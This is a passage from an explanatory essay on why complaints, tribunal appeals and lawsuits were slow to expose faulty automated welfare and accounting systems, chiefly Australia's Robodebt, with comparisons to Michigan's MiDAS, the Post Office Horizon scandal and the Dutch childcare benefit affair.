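Officials can also mistake a low complaint rate for a low error rate. In *Centrelink Debt*, the transcript of a January 2017 interview, Porter, then Australia's social services minister, cited 276 complaints among 169,000 completed Robodebt reviews, or 0.16%, as evidence of the system's success. If hardly anyone complains, the imaginary agency has a similar rate, about 0.2%, both before and after a fault that makes 2% of its decisions wrong. Porter also said that 80% of the letters had led to a debt and that the information behind them was correct. But the program could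 raise a debt simply because someone had not replied.

Few people complained to the Ombudsman either. The Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee's *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017) reports 331 complaints to his office about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. Human Services sent debt notices under the online system to 126,571 people during 2016, so there was about one complaint for every 380 recipients. The periods do not match exactly, and some of the debts were genuine, but the lower rows of the table are clearly plausible.

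But the Ombudsman's office did notice the rise. It received 1,563 approaches about Centrelink in January 2017, compared with 835 the previous July, an increase too large to be chance. A former senior official at the office told the Royal Commission that a jump in complaints had prompted the investigation, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The resulting report did not call averaging unlawful, and the government used it to defend the scheme.

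### Why successful appeals do not reveal the error rate

The results of complaints and appeals can mislead as much as their number. In six of Glenn's case studies, staff reduced debts totalling about $20,600 by 92%, to about $1,700. The false share of all the money claimed through Robodebt may be different, because Glenn chose these cases as illustrations from among people who had complained.

The same problem affects the overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose that 20% of an agency's 10,000 decisions are wrong. Of the 2,000 people with wrong decisions, 10 (0.5%) appeal. Of the 8,000 with correct decisions, 8 (0.1%) appeal. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 10 of the 18 appeals succeed, or about 56%.

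Appeals alone do not show how many of an agency's decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 20% of them wrong, and 18 people appeal, 10 of them successfully. A critic might conclude that more than half of the agency's decisions are wrong, while a minister might reply that reviewers have overturned only 0.1% of them. The same appeal results could come from an agency with an error rate of 1%, if 10% of the 100 people with wrong decisions appealed and about 0.08% of the others did.

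More generally, if *e* is the error rate, *a* the share of people with wrong decisions who appeal and *b* the share of people with correct decisions who appeal, the overturn rate is *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*). It equals the error rate only when both groups are equally likely to appeal. An agency could therefore lower its overturn rate by discouraging people with good cases from appealing. If the share of people with wrong decisions who appeal fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the overturn rate would fall from 56% to 20% without the agency correcting any errors.

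Only a small fraction of Robodebt debts reached a tribunal, so the scheme's overturn rate was weak evidence about the debts that people paid without objecting. A random sample of all decisions avoids this problem because it does not depend on who objects.

### When complaints had an effect

Complaints had the most effect when many people discovered the problem at the same time, as pupils in England did with their exam grades. Robodebt letters arrived over several months, but after the full launch in September 2016, thousands of people still faced the same problem at about the same time. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, part of a Senate inquiry's report, describes how individuals and whistleblowers raised concerns in December 2016 and January 2017, and how journalists reported a high error rate.

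Some people also learned from press coverage that they were affected. One man checked his online account in January 2017 after seeing the news and found two letters about a discrepancy in his income. The deadline for replying had already passed. After he gave his earnings by phone, staff found that he owed nothing. But the publicity also led many people to complain to the Ombudsman about debts that they wrongly believed came from the new system, which accounted for only about 8% of Centrelink's debt notices in 2016.

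Organised groups can compare cases that an agency handles separately. Wilkie (2023), in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, recalls hearing from many distressed constituents in 2016 as an Australian member of parliament, and raising the matter with the Ombudsman and ministers. After the minister cited the low number of formal complaints, the campaign group Enough is Enough Australia (2017) encouraged people to make more and explained where to lodge them in *How to Contact the Ombudsman*. The campaign made the official figures a more accurate record of discontent, but harder to compare with earlier months.

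In the Netherlands, lawyers for the parents attracted press coverage, and then the ombudsman and individual members of parliament asked more questions. An official committee later proposed compensation for parents in one of the group investigations. The Venice Commission presents these events as a sequence, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. British postmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance in 2009, but the Post Office kept denying that Horizon was at fault until about 555 claimants defeated it in court in 2019. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, has since admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*).

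Campaigners do not always get a fair hearing. Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the Australian government often ignored advocates' warnings about Robodebt, and that the media discredited them. She has an interest in defending advocates because she works for Economic Justice Australia, which represents legal services for people on benefits. But her account is consistent with how long the scheme lasted.

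Complaints can also lead an agency to improve its service without fixing the error behind them. In January 2017 Human Services sorted the complaints about Robodebt by what was wrong with its service, and found that people were confused by the letters, unsure what to do and calling the wrong phone line. It therefore put the helpline number in the letters, sent the first ones by registered post and gave people 28 days to reply instead of 21. These improvements probably helped some people avoid a false debt. But the department continued averaging, although the National Anti-Corruption Commission notes that critics had suggested by the end of 2016 that it might be unlawful.

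### What better complaint systems cost

The change that takes the least staff time is to record every dispute about a decision, including those staff settle on the first call, along with what the person says is wrong. If each record takes a minute, 60,000 disputes a year would take 1,000 hours, less than one person's working year. Managers may find the political consequences harder to accept than the extra work, because the published number of complaints will rise even if the agency is making no more mistakes.

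Making it easier to complain costs more, because the agency has to pay people to answer the additional complaints, but it can reveal a fault sooner. The Venice Commission recommends simple, informal procedures for large benefit systems, and a duty on officials to tell people how to complain. Agencies may worry that this will attract unfounded complaints and hide the useful ones, but the alarm would come sooner even if both kinds became ten times as common. In the earlier example, the agency would receive 200 ordinary complaints a week instead of 20, and one extra complaint a week about the fault instead of one every ten weeks. The alarm would take 1,800 weeks instead of 18,000, and sorting complaints by cause would shorten that further.

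Talking to people before raising a debt is even more expensive. Human Services expected to do about 783,000 Robodebt reviews in the 2016–17 financial year, according to Glenn. A 20-minute conversation per review would have taken 261,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 160 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each, and would have used up part of the promised savings.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, and asked the government to consider a dedicated phone line for advocates and a group to report on claimants' experiences. It also wanted the government to consider legal centres' public role when deciding their funding. According to Services Australia, the government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. Legal centres will sometimes embarrass the government that funds them, which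 makes them useful but also puts their funding at risk.

Front-line staff are another source of warnings, and the Royal Commission recommended that managers have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback. The Mandarin reports that some public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns about Robodebt, and that some left the public service. Such a process would not have helped them much if their managers were unwilling to listen.

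The agency can also stop collecting a debt while somebody disputes it, as the Royal Commission recommended. Victoria Legal Aid had seen cases in which collection continued even during a formal review. Some people who owe the money will object just to gain time, but at an interest rate of 4%, waiting three months for 2,000 dollars costs the government only 20 dollars. Collecting a false debt of the same size takes 2,000 dollars from somebody who may need it for rent.

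## Appeals to tribunals: winning a case without changing the system

Someone whose complaint fails can appeal to a tribunal. Unlike a call handler, a tribunal can cancel a debt even if the agency disagrees. Australia's tribunal questioned income averaging in hundreds of appeals from 2016, but the government kept raising debts this way until November 2019.

### One decision at a time

In merits review, a tribunal member decides the case afresh instead of looking for a flaw in the agency's reasoning. The member must reach what Australian lawyers call the "correct or preferable" decision. According to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the member can leave the agency's decision as it is, vary it, replace it or send it back for reconsideration.

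This suits a person with a false debt, because she does not have to identify a legal error and can bring payslips that the agency never saw. It is also fairly quick. The median time for first-tier welfare appeals was nine weeks in 2020–21 and 15 weeks in 2023–24, according to the *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* by the Administrative Review Council, the official body that monitors Australia's system of administrative law.

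But the tribunal member's order covers only the decision under appeal. If the woman with the false debt of 3,080 dollars appeals and wins, her debt falls to zero. A former colleague who worked the same fortnights still owes his because he has not appealed, and the program will average the next person's income the same way.

A tribunal member's reasons for cancelling one debt can also apply to many others. If the member finds only that the department has not proved what this person earned, income averaging might still prove someone else's debt. If the member finds that averaging cannot prove any debt, that finding undermines every debt based on it. An official who records only the outcomes would enter both cases as "debt cancelled".

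Many disputes never reach a tribunal, because people first have to ask for a review inside the agency. Services Australia does not publish how many people ask for one or how many succeed. The Administrative Review Council cites evidence given to earlier inquiries that staff refused some people a formal review or steered them towards a less formal reassessment. If that reassessment cancels the debt, no tribunal rules on how the program calculated it.

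### Averaging in the tribunal

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard these cases until 2024, handled welfare appeals in two tiers. First-tier hearings were private, the applicant was normally the only party present, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second review, where the department had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

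Between 2016 and 2022, according to Kyrou, the first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it. The department took none of the 431 to the second tier. ("The department" here covers both Human Services and Social Services.)

Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on tribunals for almost 40 years, made one of the clearest of these rulings in March 2017. Before the hearing, he used a legal power to put questions of law to the department and invited it to attend, but it did not. In its written submissions, the department left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the department's decision aside. He held that an average calculated from employers' reports to the tax office was not enough to prove an overpayment and could not create a debt in law, so the method was unlawful.

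The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling. It then kept averaging and did not mention the ruling to the tribunal members who heard later cases. Kyrou thinks it should have told them, because Australian agencies must act as "model litigants", which includes pointing out arguments for the other side that the tribunal seems to have overlooked. The law required the head of the department to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, but the Royal Commission found that nobody had passed on the adverse ones.

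In May 2018 an internal recommendation gave a franker reason for not challenging another ruling. A challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the scheme's whole approach. By accepting the loss, the department gave up one debt but avoided a public case that could put all the others at risk. As long as it accepted each loss, nobody outside could see how many there were.

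Carney ruled against averaging four more times in 2017. That September he learned by email that his appointment would not continue. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that he lost his position as part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny of the scheme. The Canberra Times reports that he was "actually pleased", because he could criticize Robodebt publicly several months sooner. He published a journal article about it in 2018, which anybody could read and which officials and some politicians noticed. The Royal Commission concluded that this article, together with the youth allowance ruling, prompted Social Services to ask Clayton Utz for the advice that it then left in draft. Carney's five rulings were private and had apparently not led anyone to seek outside advice.

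### Five debts in 10,000

In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney puts the number of unlawful debts under the scheme at 794,000 and estimates that the tribunal dealt with 0.05% of them.

The estimate is consistent with the 431 adverse decisions, or 5.4 per 10,000 debts. Including the 114 decisions that accepted averaging raises the rate to 6.9. These rates are approximate because the decisions run to 2022 and some may concern more than one debt, but on any reasonable count, fewer than one debt in 1,000 reached a tribunal member who ruled on averaging.

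In the same interview Carney refers to 220 rulings of illegality, about half of 431, without explaining the difference. The two figures most likely count different things. The 431 decisions include every case in which a member was not satisfied that the debt was accurate because the department had used averaging. Only some of those members also held that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and Carney may be counting only these. He may also have used an earlier count. The 220 figure is the better measure of how often members told the department that the method was illegal, while 431 better measures how often averaging failed to prove a debt.

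Appeals are a form of voice, but people could win hundreds of them without costing the department enough money to make it reconsider. The 794,000 debts came to about 1.75 billion dollars, or roughly 2,200 dollars each. If the debts in the 431 cases were of average size, losing every case would have cost the department about 950,000 dollars. A published ruling against averaging would have put the rest of the 1.75 billion at risk.

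### Could the department rely on the members who disagreed?

The department justified continuing to use averaging on the grounds that tribunal members had not uniformly rejected it. This position has some logic, because one member's ruling does not bind another, and if an agency had to change its practice after every adverse decision, a single member's mistake could force a change.

The figures do little to support the department, though, because 79% of the 545 decisions went against averaging. The Royal Commission found, as The Canberra Times reports, that the 114 decisions accepting averaging had not considered the legislation and legal principles that might make it unlawful. Carney's decisions had considered them, so the 114 do not amount to an opposing opinion on that legal question.

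The department also helped to keep the members divided. Because decisions were not published, a member hearing a case in 2018 might not know that a colleague had ruled on the same method a year earlier, and the department, which knew about both cases, did not mention the earlier one. If the department sincerely thought the 114 were right, it could have asked the second tier for a fresh decision on any of the 431 without first identifying a legal error, which a court would have required. The members' disagreement was a good reason to seek a more authoritative ruling, but the department used it to justify not seeking one.

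Carney accuses the government of having "gamed" the tribunal. The May 2018 recommendation supports him, at least on that occasion. In other cases, the department's lawyers decided against an appeal because they found no error of law in the ruling. That is a proper reason not to appeal, but it is hard to reconcile with the department continuing to do what the tribunal had found unlawful.

### When an agency obeys one ruling at a time

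A later Australian dispute, over income apportionment, shows the difficulty from the agency's side. Income apportionment divides the pay on one payslip between benefit fortnights. In 2024 the tribunal interpreted the relevant provision in a way that the Department of Social Services thought was wrong. The department appealed and paused the other cases that the ruling affected. If someone wanted a decision without waiting, the department applied its own interpretation rather than the tribunal's.

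The department turned out to be right. Kyrou (2026), in *Identifying and Notifying Systemic Issues*, notes that the High Court, Australia's highest court, upheld its reading in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services*. If officials had immediately recalculated every case on the tribunal's interpretation, they would have had to decide again what to do about all of them after the High Court's ruling. Obeying a tribunal promptly causes problems when the tribunal is mistaken, and nobody knows at the time whether it is.

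Social Services took this disagreement to a court, which settled it for everyone. In the Robodebt cases, by contrast, the department neither appealed nor changed its practice, so the question stayed open as long as nobody else could force an answer.

The United States had a larger dispute of this kind in the early 1980s, when the Social Security Administration was ending disability benefits for hundreds of thousands of people. A federal appeals court covering the western states ruled that the agency could not end benefits without evidence that the person's condition had improved. The agency accepted the result for the people who had sued but announced that it would not apply the court's reasoning to others, a practice known as nonacquiescence. Everyone else had to appeal separately, and those too ill or too poor to do so lost their benefits. In 1984 Congress passed a law requiring the agency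 to show medical improvement. The agency's open defiance of the court had given critics something to attack, whereas Robodebt's officials could do much the same thing quietly because the rulings against them were private.

The Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) now says that Australian agencies that disagree with a ruling on the law may appeal, ask for a stay that suspends the ruling, or pause the cases it affects. Otherwise, the council expects them to apply the law as stated in the ruling to later cases as well as the one decided. It also wants them to tell the public their position while an appeal is under way. Under these rules, the department could still have contested Carney's ruling, but it could not have ignored the ruling and continued averaging.

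### The new tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal on 14 October 2024. Five features of the law that created it respond to Robodebt. Kyrou, its first president, argues that together they would have exposed the scheme's illegality by about March 2017, 32 months before the government's announcement. He is describing his own institution's powers, so its early record is a useful check on his optimism.

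The president of the Administrative Review Tribunal can refer a case that raises an important issue to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy. Other members hearing similar cases must normally take the panel's decisions into account, although they are not bound by them as they would be by a court's. The tribunal can therefore use the panel to settle a disagreement like the one over averaging. In its first eight and a half months, the tribunal received 146 requests to use the panel and referred 18 cases to it. The panel made one substantive decision in that time, in a case involving the online safety regulator, about when a tribunal should return a matter to the original decision-maker. It had not yet played the role Kyrou imagines for it in a scandal on the scale of Robodebt.

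Tribunal members can now require the department to attend a hearing, whereas Carney could require it to make submissions but not to attend. In welfare cases, the department still stays away from the first review by default. Many advocates want it that way, because claimants who have had bad experiences with Centrelink find it easier to speak when nobody from the government is in the room. But it also means that nobody has to defend the program unless the member sees a reason to summon someone.

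The new law also narrowed an absent agency's general duty to assist the tribunal, which now applies only to steps that the law or the tribunal requires it to take. In August 2025 the Administrative Review Council asked the public what effect the department's absence was having and whether its role should change. There appears to be no published count of how often tribunal members have used their power to compel the department to take part.

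**Publication.** The tribunal must publish a decision if its president considers that it contains a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy or administration. Carney's ruling would surely have qualified. The tribunal's policy is also to publish a broad cross-section of its other decisions. Publication is probably the most useful of the five changes for people outside government, because a lawyer with one averaging case could have found and cited the other rulings. Someone must still recognise that a short decision about one person's debt has wider importance.

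A less prominent change gives claimants another way to get a public ruling. They can now appeal from the first review to the Federal Court on a question of law, without going through a second review.

The tribunal's president, Kyrou, can formally notify ministers and agencies of a problem that affects many decisions. The tribunal finalises more than 65,000 cases a year under over 400 laws and other instruments, so he has asked all members and staff to look out for such problems, including the repeated misapplication of a law. By July 2026 he had issued two notices. The first, in December 2024, arose from the apportionment dispute and concerned whether agencies should follow a tribunal's interpretation until a court overturns it.

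The second concerned an automated system that lets the tax office take a supposed debt out of a parent's tax refund if the family appears to have been overpaid benefits. In *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025*, Kyrou (2025) warned the Treasurer and the Commissioner of Taxation that this could cause severe hardship. The process took no account of a parent's circumstances, even if she had already agreed a repayment plan or a pause with Services Australia, and the notices did not tell her how to challenge it. Both agencies also maintained that taking the refund was not a decision the tribunal could review.

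Merits review has a gap that would remain even if more people appealed. A tribunal can review a decision only if a law gives it the power to do so, and when a computer moves money from one account to another, an agency can argue that nobody has made a decision. One tribunal found out about this problem because a member of its registry staff noticed a pattern in other family benefits cases.

The government stopped funding the Administrative Review Council in the 2015–16 budget, as Robodebt was beginning, though the law that created the council remained in force. The Royal Commission found that the council could have monitored the unpublished decisions and reported on the department's conduct. The new law revived the council, whose members include the tribunal's president and the ombudsman. An agency that receives a notice of a systemic issue must now tell the council within three months what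 it has done or plans to do.

The revived council is independent of the agencies it examines, but it has been slow. In March 2025 it decided not to hold an inquiry into the first notice, and instead published a statement of position 18 months after the notice. It opened an inquiry into the tax refunds in November 2025. According to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026), that inquiry was unfinished eight months later, although a bill before parliament dealt with part of the problem. A separate inquiry into welfare appeals, due by 30 June 2026, was also unfinished at the end of July. A faulty program can raise many debts in that time, so the council is better suited to changing how agencies behave in general than to stopping a particular agency quickly.

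The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended changes inside the departments, including systems for spotting important tribunal rulings and taking them to senior officials. Such systems could work faster than anything the tribunal does, because an agency receives every ruling against it on the day of the decision. They would also make it much harder for the head of a department to say that she had not been told about a ruling.

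### Settling before a ruling

An agency can still avoid an authoritative ruling by giving the claimant what she wants. If the president had referred a Robodebt case to the guidance panel, the department could have offered to cancel the debt. Kyrou acknowledges that the panel would then probably have made an order by consent without deciding whether averaging was lawful. In 2019 the government similarly ended the first court challenge to the scheme by wiping the debt before the hearing.

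Settlement is routine in welfare appeals. About half of the second-tier cases in the old tribunal were settled, and about 80%, including withdrawals, ended without a tribunal decision after a hearing. Most of these settlements were probably unremarkable. For example, a claimant might find a missing payslip and the department might accept it, leaving nothing to dispute.

Published decisions can mislead when an agency chooses which cases to settle. Suppose 100 people appeal against debts produced by the same unlawful method. The agency settles with the 80 who have the best evidence and lawyers, cancelling their debts, and wins 15 of the 20 cases that go to a hearing. The published decisions then show the agency winning three-quarters of the time, although 85 of the 100 people had their debts cancelled. Publishing decisions is therefore not enough on its own, and could make the method look sounder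 than it is.

Forbidding such settlements would be harsh. A woman who needs the money for rent has no duty to continue her case for the benefit of strangers, and she may lose if she refuses a good offer. The tribunal is also supposed to resolve cases quickly and cheaply. The Attorney-General's Department has argued for more negotiation at the first review for this reason, and the council has asked whether it would help. More negotiation would probably help the people who appeal, but it would also leave fewer rulings for everybody else to rely on.

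The president's power to report systemic issues partly solves the problem because it does not depend on a ruling. Kyrou points out that he could alert ministers and the council when he referred a case to the panel, so they would know about the issue even if the case settled. The notice about tax refunds similarly came from a pattern across cases. But the president cannot use a notice to order an agency to stop, and staff can only recognise a pattern if enough cases reach them. If people appealed at the rate Carney estimated, a faulty program that raised 10,000 false debts would produce about five appeals. If four of those settled or lapsed, as at the old second tier, only one would lead to a decision that anyone could read.

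## Court cases: when judges stopped a system and when they upheld it

When a tribunal cancels one false debt, the program that produced it keeps running. But a court can declare the method unlawful, forbid the agency to use it and punish officials who disobey. Its rulings on the law bind the lower courts and tribunals that hear later cases. It can also order an agency to hand over emails, error logs and technical manuals that no claimant could otherwise see. In many countries, one person can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position through a class action or group litigation.

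In judicial review, a court considers only whether the law allowed the agency to decide as it did. This suits systemic errors, because if a formula is unlawful, it is unlawful for everyone. But because courts have wider power, their mistakes can also harm more people. If a tribunal member wrongly accepts a bad method, one person loses, whereas a mistake by the highest court can settle the matter against everyone, as happened in the Netherlands.

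### The debt that disappeared

Robodebt harmed its first victims in April 2015, but nobody challenged it in court until February 2019. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks had already told a conference of administrative lawyers that income averaging was unlawful. The Mandarin reports that the general counsel of Human Services was in the audience and passed a summary to Campbell, who led the department at the time.

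Cost helps explain the delay. Suppose a woman wants to challenge a false debt of 2,200 dollars, about the scheme's average, and each side will spend 50,000 dollars on lawyers. In Australia the loser normally pays most of the winner's costs. If she wins, she saves 2,200 dollars, and if she loses, she is 100,000 dollars worse off than if she had paid the debt. She would have to be almost 98% sure of winning for the case to make financial sense.

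Victoria Legal Aid, which the government funds, could take that risk for her. In *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020) describe two cases they ran there, with Hanks as the barrister. Their first client, Madeleine Masterton, had studied and worked part-time several years earlier. In June 2018 Centrelink told her that she owed $3,725, plus a 10% penalty. Within a week of her filing the case, Centrelink had cut the debt to $603. At the first hearing, the government asked for time to recalculate again. It then used the income she had originally declared and found that she owed nothing.

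The government then argued that the court had nothing left to decide, because Australia's federal courts can rule only on a real dispute between the parties and officials had removed the disputed debt. They had good reason to avoid a ruling. In March 2019 the government's lawyers advised that the case "does not appear to be hopeless", according to The Mandarin. Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, which records a statement in parliament after the scheme had ended, quotes more direct advice from that month that Masterton had good prospects of showing that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

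The speaker, a political opponent of the ministers who had run Robodebt, also said that the government had cut debts to zero 76 other times when people took it to court. Other legal systems make this tactic harder. English judges may hear a public law case that no longer matters to the claimant if there is a good public reason to do so. In the United States, once a judge has allowed a claim to go ahead as a class action, the agency usually cannot end it by paying off the person who brought it.

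### The tax refund

Victoria Legal Aid responded by filing a second case, in June 2019, for Deanna Amato. She had worked full-time until she became a student in February 2012, then took casual shifts and received a student benefit for six fortnights between April and June. Centrelink averaged her earnings over the year, which made her income in those fortnights look almost four times as high as it was. It claimed she owed roughly 3,000 dollars, sent eight letters to an address she had left, and added the penalty when she did not answer. It then took her tax refund of 1,710 dollars, although she had stopped claiming benefits years earlier.

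After she sued, Centrelink obtained payslips from her former employer and concluded that it had overpaid her by $1.48. Documents she later requested showed that it had underpaid her by just over $480.

Wiping this debt probably did less to end the case, because the government had already taken her money and she could still claim interest on it. The claim came to 92 dollars. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) gives the sequence that followed:

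- On 11 November her lawyers filed their legal arguments.
- On 19 November news outlets reported that Human Services would stop raising debts from averaging alone.
- On 25 November the government conceded in a letter to the court that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful.
- On 27 November a judge made orders that both sides had agreed.

According to the agreed reasoning, officials had assumed without evidence that Amato earned the same amount every fortnight. Her own fortnightly declarations were evidence against this. Officials therefore had no rational basis for concluding that she owed a debt.

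The prospect of a judgment stopped Robodebt before any judge had heard the full argument. The government confirmed that it had changed the policy after receiving legal advice about the pending cases, and by then it also had the Solicitor-General's opinion. The agreed orders concerned only Amato's debt, and in April 2020 her lawyers were still waiting to hear what Centrelink would do about potentially hundreds of thousands of others.

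### What the class action could not see

The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action, *Prygodicz*, on 19 November 2019, the day news of the change broke. The case therefore came too late to end averaging and dealt instead with money and responsibility. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, approved a settlement of $112 million, on top of the refunds the government had already promised. He also declared that debts based only on averaging were invalid for the whole group, which the Amato orders had not done.

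Murphy thought the case could go ahead only because the firm worked on a no-win, no-fee basis and promised to pay the government's costs if it lost. He doubted that a commercial funder would have taken the case. The claimants' reasonable costs came to 8.4 million dollars, nearly 4,000 times the average debt.

The claimants had also alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully. Murphy saw little evidence of this. But the Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never received. In September 2024 two members of the group asked to appeal against the settlement, arguing that Murphy would have rejected it if he had seen what the Royal Commission uncovered.

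The government agreed to a new settlement before the appeal was heard. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set the old one aside and approved up to 548.5 million dollars more, almost five times the original sum. The claim now included misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. Beach accepted that this is hard to prove, but considered the case stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were already apparent.

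The judge was approving a settlement, so no trial has tested what the officials knew. Politics may also have influenced the amount, since a government led by the scheme's former opponents agreed to pay it. Still, the claimants and their debts were the same as before, and the biggest change was in the evidence available to their lawyers. An ordinary lawsuit had not obtained that evidence, although courts can order disclosure.

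### Nearly seven years before the merits

In Michigan, the agency changed its practice soon after a lawsuit, but compensation came slowly. Unemployed workers and their supporters sued in federal court in April 2015, asking the court to stop the system. The agency ended its automatic fraud findings that August, although it was also under pressure from the press and other officials. In a settlement in early 2017, it agreed to review the findings from the automated period and to have people, rather than the program, decide whether somebody had committed fraud.

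The federal settlement did not compensate the people accused. The US Constitution generally prevents federal courts from ordering a state to pay damages, so Grant Bauserman and two others brought a class action in Michigan state court in September 2015. They argued that the state had taken their property without due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

The state replied that they were too late. Michigan law gave people six months to notify the state of a claim like this, and the parties disagreed about when that period began. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that it began when the agency accused Bauserman of fraud, which meant he had missed the deadline. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it began when the agency took his money, which saved his claim and one other but not the third.

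Under the first rule, an agency would have benefited from waiting. It could have accused someone in January, left the finding in an online account she never opened, and taken her tax refund in August, after her deadline to object had passed.

After three and a half years, the courts had decided only whether the lawsuit was filed in time. The state next argued that the Michigan constitution did not entitle people to damages for this kind of violation. It lost 4–3 in July 2022 and announced the $20 million settlement three months later. The state could make each of these arguments in good faith, and the close vote suggests that the last one was reasonable. But for nearly seven years, the arguments together kept the courts from examining how MiDAS had treated people.

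### Two judgments on the same software

Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, England. When the Post Office's computer system, Horizon, showed shortfalls of about 25,000 pounds, he blamed the system, and the Post Office sued him. He could not afford a lawyer. Because he had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove they were wrong, but he had no access to the records that might have shown this. In 2007 the judge found that the losses were real and ordered Castleton to pay them, along with 321,000 pounds in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

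Documents that emerged at the public inquiry indicate that the Post Office pursued Castleton partly to deter others from blaming Horizon. It had thousands of other branches to consider, while Castleton had only his own, so it could justify spending far more than the debt was worth.

The group action led by Alan Bates, another former postmaster, removed these disadvantages. It began in April 2016 with money from a commercial litigation funder, and its hundreds of claimants could compare their experiences and pay for a computer expert. The judge, Fraser, ruled on the contracts first, holding in March 2019 that the Post Office had to act in good faith and could not automatically hold postmasters liable for every shortfall. The Post Office responded by asking him to withdraw from the case for apparent bias, but he refused, as did the Court of Appeal.

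Documents were decisive in the second trial. The Post Office had resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors, and had long denied that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts from outside the branch. The log and evidence from Fujitsu's current and former engineers contradicted the Post Office's account. In December 2019 Fraser ruled that the original Horizon was not remotely robust and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. Castleton, now one of the claimants, had disputed the same system 12 years earlier.

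The Post Office settled for 57.75 million pounds, but lawyers and the litigation funder took about 46 million, leaving roughly 20,000 pounds for each claimant. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had spent more than 100 million pounds of public money defending Horizon (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). At the time, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a conviction based on Capture, the branch accounting software that preceded Horizon.

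### The presumption that computers work

The rules on computer evidence in the criminal courts of England and Wales also favoured Horizon. From 1984, a statute required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it had been working properly, or at least that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, as Baroness Chakrabarti explained in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament. Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

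A defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault, which is usually in logs that the other side controls. A judge may refuse to order disclosure unless she can already point to something wrong. A postmaster who knew only that the figures were impossible could not easily get such an order.

The old rule would not necessarily have saved the postmasters. In 1993 the country's highest court accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, although she was not a computer expert. A Post Office manager could probably have given similar assurances about Horizon. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office often failed to do so. Without the presumption, prosecutors would have had to address Horizon's reliability, but they might not have done so honestly.

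In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back the 1984 rule. Her more flexible March version would have let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and required them to be satisfied that disputed evidence was reliable. The government was concerned that, because computers are now everywhere, a strict test could burden ordinary trials in which nobody doubts the phone records. But Lord Arbuthnot read the House the minister's own comparison, which described tighter rules in France, Germany and India. He pointed out that those countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt (Parallel Parliament).

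Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister seemed determined to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. The resulting Victims and Courts Act is dated 8 May 2026, according to UK Parliament. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made in June, did not change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence. Almost seven years after Fraser's judgment, a defendant still had to produce evidence that the computer was not working properly.

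### The Dutch court that agreed with the tax authority

Dutch parents took disputes about childcare benefit to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. The court could bind the tax authority, but for most of a decade it upheld the demand for full repayment.

The court first accepted that a parent who could not show she had paid her whole share of childcare costs had no right to any benefit for the year, because the benefit was only a contribution to those costs. Under a second statute, a recipient whose final entitlement was lower than the advance owed the entire difference. The court read this as requiring the authority to recover the full amount, however small the shortfall or severe the hardship.

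On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned both steps. It held that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had actually paid. It also noted that the second statute set the amount the parent owed but did not require the authority to collect all of it. Because the authority had a choice about collection, the general rule of Dutch administrative law applied, under which the harm a decision does must not be out of proportion to its purpose.

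Under the old reading, a parent who paid only 11,500 euros of a 12,000-euro childcare bill had to repay her entire 10,000-euro benefit. Under a proportional calculation, the state covers five-sixths of the 11,500 euros she paid, or 9,583 euros, and she repays 417 euros.

Parliament had not changed the relevant words, so the milder reading had always been available. But the judges now knew more about the consequences, after years of cases, the ombudsman's report and mounting press coverage. In November 2021 the court published a review of its own conduct, apologised to the parents and acknowledged that it had kept to the strict line for too long. Judges had given great weight to treating everyone alike and to what they believed the legislature wanted.

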